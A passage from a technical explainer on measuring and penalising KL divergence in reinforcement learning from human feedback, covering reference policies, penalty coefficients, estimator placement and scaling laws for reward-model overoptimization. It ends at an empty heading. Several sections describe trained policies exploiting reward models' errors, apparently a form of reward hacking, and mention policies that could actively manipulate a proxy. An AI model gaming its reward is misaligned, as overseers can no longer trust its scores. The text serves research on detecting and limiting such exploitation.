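
Before training starts, a team chooses a reference model and decides how heavily to penalise divergence from it. These choices determine much of what a KL reading will mean.

### The model to measure from

Most teams use the supervised fine-tuned model, before any reinforcement learning, as the reference, according to the survey *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). The KL divergence then measures only what reinforcement learning changed. Other teams skip supervised fine-tuning and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. The base model is then the reference, and part of the divergence comes from learning to answer questions in the expected format. A divergence of 20 nats would be less surprising in such a run than in one that started from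 a model already tuned for the task.

A team with both a base model and a supervised model may want to know the distance from each. The two distances are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The last term averages over the policy's responses, so it differs from the supervised model's own divergence from the base model. Adding separately measured divergences therefore gives the wrong total, and the team has to score the policy's responses with both the supervised model and the base model.

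The reference policy can include a sampling setting such as temperature. Ziegler and colleagues wanted less random text, so before training they divided the model's logits (the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities) by 0.7 for story continuations and 0.5 for news summaries. They used the adjusted model as both the starting point for training and the reference. If they had used the unadjusted model as the reference, the KL divergence would have been above zero before the first update.

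Some published KL curves have no fixed reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains models from scratch in its controlled experiments, so it penalises divergence from the snapshot that generated the current batch. *FIPO* (2026) charts a "policy KL" measured from the previous state of the policy. A rise in this kind of curve means the policy's steps are getting bigger, but the curve doesn't measure how far the policy is from where it started.

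### Resetting the reference

The reference policy can also change during a run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training one 32-billion-parameter model with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) explains why a team might do this. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU hours. As training went on, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. This is a little surprising because β was 0.0001, so a KL of 100 nats should give a penalty of only 0.01. The k3 estimator may be partly responsible, because one token whose probability has fallen to 1/5,000 of its reference value adds about 4,990 to k3, or 0.5 after multiplication by β.

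The team's remedy was a "hard reset", which made a recent snapshot of the policy the new reference and cleared the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. They did this when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving, sometimes with a sudden spike in the divergence. Performance on programming problems recovered after one such reset. Each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer state, so we can't credit the recovery to the new reference alone.

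Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the measured KL divergence to zero but doesn't undo any change in the model. Suppose the original reference uses a phrase in one of every million responses. Training raises that to 2.2% of responses, the team resets the reference, and further training raises it to 99.8%. The measured divergence is 0.19 nats just before the reset and 3.8 nats at the end. The final model's divergence from the original reference is 13.8 nats, more than three times the sum of those two measurements.

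Resetting the reference in response to a spike is especially risky if the cause is unknown. If the cause was reward exploitation, the new reference already contains the exploit, and the penalty discourages the policy from unlearning it. A team that resets should keep the original model, score fresh responses with it at regular intervals, and plot the divergence from the original beside the divergence from the current reference, with the resets marked.

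### What the penalty coefficient does

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, multiply each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

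Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the unique optimum.

The exponential makes the optimum very sensitive to β. Suppose that responses containing the earlier one-in-a-million phrase score 1 point higher than all others.

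| β | Share of responses with the phrase at the optimum | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

A phrase with reference probability p and a reward advantage Δ appears in half of all responses when β is about Δ/ln(1/p), which is 0.072 in this example. Halving β can therefore take an exploit from almost completely suppressed to hardly suppressed at all. Developers rarely know Δ or p for an exploit they haven't seen yet.

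Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This makes published values of β hard to compare. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2, but those values depend on the scale of their reward model. In GRPO, the scale changes from prompt to prompt because the method divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group.

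Frequently resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the penalty's restraint on total movement, even though β stays the same. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that if training reaches the exact optimum before each reset, the policy after t stages is proportional to the original reference times exp(t·r/β). That is the optimum for a single stage with coefficient β/t. For example, two stages at β = 0.1 raise the phrase's probability to 2.2% and then 99.8%, and a single stage at β = 0.05 would also raise it to 99.8%.

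Huang and colleagues still argue for resets. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six, and prove that basic policy-gradient training can make that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Training then stalls because the policy hardly ever produces the response that should be reinforced. A penalty toward the fixed starting model doesn't prevent this, since a β low enough to permit a near-optimal policy is also too low to keep the best response from becoming rare. With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty and the policy can still reach the optimum. Their full guarantees cover simplified models with fixed features, so the result is a reason to try resets on large language models but doesn't prove that they work there.

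Training usually ends before the policy reaches π\*. Ziegler and colleagues could check this in an experiment using a known reward, a classifier for positive sentiment. They estimated π\* by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than π\* at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. The divergence logged in a run therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

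### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The optimal policy π\* has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the rewards are shifted so that none is above zero, exp(r/β) can be treated as the probability that a response is acceptable. π\* is then the distribution of responses from the reference policy, conditional on their being acceptable. For example, if the reward measures inoffensiveness, π\* is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive.

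Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior distribution by adjusting a simpler one until it is close. This follows from the last formula for J, in which training can reduce only the divergence from π to π\*.

Korbak and colleagues use this to argue that the penalty does more than compensate for a flawed reward. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Collapse is a problem for requests such as writing a story, where the model should be able to give many different responses.

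In the Bayesian view, a run can go wrong in two ways: the target π\* can be bad because the reward is bad, or the policy can approximate a good target poorly. The KL divergence from the reference doesn't distinguish between them. At the optimum, it equals the average reward divided by β, minus ln Z. This measures how far the reward moved the model from its prior, whether the reward reflects real preferences or errors in the reward model.

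Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines the Bayesian view from an AI safety standpoint, adds that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping a run early at a given divergence.

### A controller that holds the divergence fixed

Instead of choosing β, Ziegler and colleagues sometimes chose the divergence they wanted and let a simple feedback rule adjust β:

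$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \frac{\text{measured divergence}}{\text{target divergence}} - 1$$

Here e is the relative error, which the program keeps between −0.2 and 0.2. If the divergence is 10% above the target, β rises by 1%. The limits on e cap each change in β at 2%, so a tenfold increase in β takes at least 117 updates.

When a controller adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target of 10 nats, an alarm set at 12 won't go off whether the policy has improved its summaries or switched to an exploit, so any warning has to come from β. At the optimum for a given divergence, β equals the extra reward per additional nat. If the policy finds an easy way to raise its score, an extra nat brings more reward, and the controller has to raise β to keep the divergence at its target. A useful new skill can have the same effect, so a rising β is a reason to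 read samples but not proof of an exploit. Anyone who uses a controller should chart β as carefully as they would otherwise chart the divergence.

Adaptive controllers can also fail. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control with starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4. Some settings could still end with a KL divergence above 20, and the researchers discarded any run that did because they associated larger values with repetitive reward hacking. The filter was sensible, but it partly explains the low divergences of the surviving runs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), a PPO run under adaptive control began to lose reward partway through. The policy had moved far from its starting point, and the penalty had grown until it outweighed the reward. A falling net score could come from either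 a lower proxy reward or a larger penalty, so it also helps to chart the proxy reward before subtracting the penalty.

Adaptive control has become rare. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* of his 2026 post-training course that a rewrite of the TRL library removed its adaptive controller, and that teams now mostly use a small fixed β or none.

### In the reward or in the loss

An implementation can apply the KL penalty in the reward or in the loss. InstructGPT's training subtracted the estimated divergence from the reward and treated it as a constant. GRPO adds the estimator's formula to the loss and differentiates it. Shah and colleagues studied both placements for the k1 and k3 estimators and found that the choice can determine whether training collapses.

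The reason is that the policy affects the average of an estimator in two ways. It affects the value of the estimator on each response, and it affects how often each response appears. Differentiating the average by the product rule gives one term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}\;\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

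A penalty in the loss produces only the first term, because ordinary automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. A penalty in the reward produces only the second term.

For k1, the first term is the average of ∇ ln π, which equals the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so this term is zero on average, and the second term contains all of the correct gradient. k1 therefore works as intended in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise without restraining the policy. For k3, neither term is correct by itself. The first is the gradient of a token-by-token divergence with the reference as the first argument, and the second is the correct gradient minus the first term.

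In the earlier two-token example, the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. A correct penalty should lower the probability of A, and the exact derivative of the divergence with respect to that probability is ln 4, or 1.39. The table lists the average derivative under each configuration alongside what happened when Shah and colleagues trained language models.

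| Estimator and place | Average derivative in the example | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 1.39 | Stable |
| k1 in loss | 0 | Unstable at many settings |
| k3 in reward | −0.49 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in loss | 1.88 | Stable |

Subtracting k3 from the reward pushes the policy further from the reference. k3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so the penalty is larger for B, the token that the policy already underweights. The same estimator is excellent for tracking KL on a chart, but a good estimate of a quantity doesn't necessarily give a good estimate of its gradient.

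Shah and colleagues confirmed the biases in a tiny model of binary sequences, where they could compute the true gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with an answer checker as the reward and the starting model as the reference. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1, and the model generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each prompt.

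With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on whether it was stable at 0.1. Where training stayed stable, the results matched those without a penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed at least partly at every β.

Both of the remaining configurations trained smoothly, but k1 in the reward produced better models. Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and, outside the training domain, on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by an average of 6% (relative) on mathematics and 19% on science. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Because the larger gain was in a different domain for each model, we can't tell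 from these results whether to expect the advantage mainly inside or outside the training domain. Raising β made performance worse throughout.

Using the estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct for k1 and k3. In a shorter test on Qwen, every configuration with a correct gradient outperformed the one that used k3 only in the loss.

They also ran asynchronous training, in which the responses come from an older copy of the policy and none of the four configurations has a correct gradient. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics task again at one level. The two configurations that had been stable before remained stable, but the other two broke down, as did training without a penalty in some cases. A penalty may therefore be useful in a delayed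 system even if the team is not worried about its reward.

There are other ways to correct the gradient when the penalty is in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled, which restores the missing gradient term. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies k2, which is ½(ln r)², to whole responses. The gradient of k2 is the log-ratio times ∇ ln π, which is correct on average even though k2 itself is a biased estimate of the divergence.

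The placement of the penalty also affects how to read the KL chart. With k3 in the loss, as is usual in GRPO, training restrains KL(reference ‖ policy), while the chart normally shows KL(policy ‖ reference). The restrained quantity reacts strongly when the policy stops doing things the reference does, but only weakly when it starts doing things the reference rarely does. The penalty therefore may not hold down the number on the dashboard.

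### Training without a penalty

Many teams that train with automatic checkers have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe for training models to reason at length, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because such a model can move far from its starting point anyway. It uses a rule that checks the final answer as its reward, to avoid the hacking that reward models suffer from. *UloRL* (2025) follows DAPO in removing the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and the reference together did not fit in the memory of the two GPUs used for training.

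Large recent models have also dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement" and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose β = 0. He says that in long tasks with many tool calls, the most important failure is drift between the policy and the system that samples its responses, not drift from the starting model.

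Other evidence favours keeping the penalty. NVIDIA's team kept a small one because it slowed the loss of variety in the model's outputs and guarded against overfitting to spurious rewards. They thought the case for removal applied mainly to base models, whereas theirs could already reason coherently when training began. *APO* (2025), which trains models on images and text, compared runs with and without the penalty. The unpenalised model was better at reasoning for most of the run, but later declined while the penalised one kept improving. The unpenalised model also did consistently worse on general benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty by domain, with a weak one or none for mathematics.

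Most arguments for dropping the KL penalty concern speed, memory and benchmark scores. DAPO drops it because the model will move far from the reference policy anyway, but that is no reason to stop measuring the divergence. Lambert shows the divergence logged over about a million episodes of a run that trained OLMo-2-7B from the base model with β = 0. The reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he describes as healthy.

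Measuring the KL can also take much less compute than penalizing it, because a penalty normally needs the reference model's probabilities for every response in every batch, while a chart needs only a sample. In a run the size of Shah and colleagues', with 1,280 responses per step, scoring 256 responses every 50 steps would cover one response in 250. A team without room for a second model in memory can save checkpoints and score their responses later on the same machines. The team can even start measuring after the run has ended, if it kept the checkpoints and the starting model.

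Readings from unpenalised runs need a separate baseline, because nothing in the objective limits how high they go. For a checker that passes or fails each answer, the closed-form optimum gives a lower limit. If the reference passes a prompt with probability p, a policy that always passes must have a divergence of at least ln(1/p) on that prompt. It reaches this minimum by giving the reference's passing answers in their original proportions. This minimum is 1.4 nats for a prompt that the reference passes 25% of the time and 4.6 nats for one that it passes 1% of the time. Any further divergence comes from changes that the checker didn't require, such as longer reasoning, a new style, or a preference for one kind of passing answer over others.

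## Setting an alarm level from reward and divergence curves

A team can use a divergence chart as an alarm only if it knows roughly at what divergence further training stops helping. That level has to come from experiments that compare the divergence with a judgement of quality that training did not optimise, because the definition of KL divergence doesn't determine it.

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges. In training against one version of their reward model, lowering the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy behind their main results had a divergence of 18 nats, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The policy at 250 nats wrote the "pls halp" summaries. Quality must have started falling before 250 nats, but human comparisons are expensive,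 and a handful of policies isn't enough to locate the peak precisely.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a check that needs no new labels. They split Anthropic's preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher score, which suggests that the policies were exploiting that model's particular mistakes. The check misses any mistake that both reward models share.

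They also found that early in training the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size, but the divergence in proportion to its square. Shifting a 50:50 choice to 51:49 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, and shifting it twice as far, to 52:48, gives 0.0008, four times as much. For this reason, most later work plots reward against √KL.

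### A gold model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which let them measure whole curves. They treated the score from this "gold" model as the true reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, recording the proxy and gold scores along the way.

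They did the optimising in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n, which samples n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, and with gold scores measured from the starting policy's average, these formulas fitted the gold curves:

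$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the curves. They are unrelated to the penalty coefficient β, which was zero in most of these runs.

The researchers found both formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula has stronger support. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results when they sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

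The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and a few prompts can't show where quality peaks. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 chose one about potholes, which scored 0.55. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement, and here it rated the pothole answer above the sponge.

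### Where the fitted curves peak

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the location of its peak. For best-of-n,

$$\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is its location.) For reinforcement learning,

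$$\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right)$$

and the gold score is β_RL × d\*. Squaring d\* converts it back to nats. Because the ratio of the two coefficients sits in an exponent, a small error in either one moves the peak a long way. The table holds α_RL at 1.

| β_RL | Divergence at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
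|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 403 | 5.0 |

Lowering β_RL by 10%, from 1/3 to 0.30, nearly doubles the divergence at the peak. A team that fits this curve to noisy judgements and relies on a single estimate of the peak could easily set its alarm at twice the right level.

Fortunately, the curve is flat near the top. If u is the actual d divided by d\*, the reinforcement learning formula simplifies to

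$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = u\,(1-\ln u)$$

whatever the coefficients are. Stopping at half the peak's divergence (u = 0.71) gives up about 5% of the best possible gain, and stopping at a quarter gives up 15%. Overshooting to twice the divergence costs about 8%, and at 7.4 times the policy is no better than when it started. An alarm at half the estimated peak is therefore cheap insurance. If the estimate was twice too high, the alarm goes off right at the true peak.

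These percentages describe the average gold score. A small share of very bad responses barely moves that average, so a flat curve doesn't show that overshooting is harmless.

### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimized against the same reward model. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. If this held generally, a team could calibrate an alarm level on a small policy and use it for a large one. Two sizes are weak evidence for that, and the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

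The reward model had a much bigger effect. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α_RL worked for every proxy size, while β_RL fell steadily as the proxies grew. By the formula above, a steady fall in β_RL moves the peak to higher divergence at an increasing rate. More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't change in a simple pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones did.

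Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It made the policy diverge more slowly and settle at a lower divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. In this setting, a team could train without a penalty, save checkpoints, and keep the one nearest the best divergence. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which makes the proxy more misleading. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite, though they warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings. A team that plans to use a penalty should check its effect on their own runs.

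Reinforcement learning also reached and passed the peak at a much higher divergence than best-of-n. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of n. Stiennon and colleagues had already found, using human judges, that summaries from PPO and best-of-n were about equally good at equal proxy reward, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. An alarm calibrated on best-of-n would therefore go off much too early in a PPO run. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Their two methods looked more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score, although PPO then peaked at a higher gold score.

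### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no trained policy whose probabilities a program could look up, so researchers usually calculate its divergence from n:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking all possible responses by proxy reward, with u as a response's position from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n samples, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.2 for n = 512.

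The argument treats u as continuous, which is only approximately true because each response has some definite probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence and can be far too high. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better answer certain, which gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 3.6 nats for n = 100 and grows without limit as n increases.

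The error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 64 and δ of one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, which is negligible. Long open-ended answers usually meet this condition, but short factual answers often don't. For those cases Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses ε, the reference probability of the response that best-of-n selected:

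$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big) + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

It never exceeds the simple formula. They conjecture that its average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, also treats the expression as an upper bound and derives similar bounds for other divergences. With the reference policy as the first argument of the KL divergence, the bound is n − 1 − ln n, or about 59 nats for n = 64, compared with 3.2 when it is the second. Much experimental work uses the formula as if it were exact. Where the formula overstates the divergence, the plotted curve stretches to the right and its peak appears at too high a divergence.

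### Which failures the coefficients describe

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, which divides the causes of this effect into four types, and link three of them to the fitted coefficients.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the true reward V and the error X in the earlier proxy formula, U = V + X, are independent and normally distributed. When optimisation raises U, only a fraction Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) of the increase is true reward. If the two variances are equal, half of every increase in U is error, but the true reward keeps rising. Such noise can make α smaller than the slope of the proxy curve but can't make the gold score fall.

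Causal Goodhart has much the same effect and, in these experiments, would also affect α. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Longer answers then score higher even when they are no more informative.

Extremal Goodhart is the distributional shift described earlier, in which the policy's text becomes too unlike the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues attribute β, and therefore the eventual decline, mostly to this shift. This fits their finding that β falls as reward models get larger and presumably more robust.

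They expect their curves to contain no adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak to do it, and they warn that the formulas may break down for models that can. A curve fitted to an older, weaker policy is therefore poor evidence about one that can reason about how the scoring works. The experiments also leave out the gap between the labels and what people want, such as when a labeler picks a response that only looks right. An alarm calibrated against a gold model misses this gap too.

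### Ensembles of reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. To make the setup more realistic, they flipped 25% of the preference labels, about the rate at which human labelers disagree. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores. One method took the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracted a multiple of their variance from their average, which penalizes responses on which the reward models disagree.

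With best-of-n, neither conservative method showed overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, since one badly mistaken reward model can pull up the average. With PPO, the two conservative methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and performance suffered noticeably. The safe divergence thus depends on how a team combines its reward models as well as on their size.

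### Direct alignment

Direct preference optimization and similar methods have no separate reward model, but they can overoptimize too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three of these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty coefficients, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. In runs that allowed a large divergence, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

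The smallest model reached much higher divergences and began to decline almost at once. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, but the comparison is confounded. In direct alignment, the policy's own probabilities define the reward it learns, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models are easier to exploit.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The two shapes can predict very different peaks when a team extrapolates. The earlier curve with α_RL = 1 and β_RL = 1/3 peaks at 55 nats, while a best-of-n-shaped curve that matches it at 6.25 and 25 nats peaks at 25 nats. Between those two points the curves differ by less than 4%, which ordinary noise would hide. A team whose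 pilot run stops before quality falls therefore can't tell which peak is right.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Many teams collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds that each cover a distance d/k:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d + \beta_{\text{RL}}\ln k)$$

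After k rounds, the peak moves to k times the single-round d\*. Because d\* is measured in √KL, four rounds would raise a 55-nat peak about sixteenfold, to about 870 nats from the original model. This assumes that α_RL and β_RL stay the same in every round and that distances in √KL add up, which the paper presents as simplifications.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy and scored it with a gold model. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and ended below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The reward models had become harder to exploit, so the coefficients changed between rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth.

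The most robust recipe was to train each reward model on all the preferences collected so far and to restart the policy from the supervised model every time. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, an overoptimized policy usually failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A missed alarm is therefore more serious than the flat curve suggests, because collecting new labels may not repair the policy. The team should keep an earlier checkpoint to go back to.

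### Two replications from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe divergence should grow with the amount of preference data. They analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

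$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the gain can grow with √K, much as Bai and colleagues had guessed. Once K passes the logarithm, further divergence can't buy any more true reward, because the data contain too little information about which responses are best. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats.

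They tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. For that proxy, plain ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, while M fit much worse, at 0.571. The experiments support the predicted height of the peak, but they didn't directly test the rule for the budget. They also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no policy training. PPO needs far more divergence for the same gain, so the figure of 2.3 nats doesn't carry over to it, but doubling the labels probably doesn't justify doubling the budget there either.

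A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not be an adequate substitute for calibration. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reported a different result for language models that compare two stories and give their verdicts in text. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the test set at every size, but judges that answered immediately trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge.

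A policy trained against one reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which converts win rates into points, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. The gold judge answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that did the same, and a smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. Even so, the rating fell with a reward model that had looked better on the test set.

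### Calibrating on a pilot run

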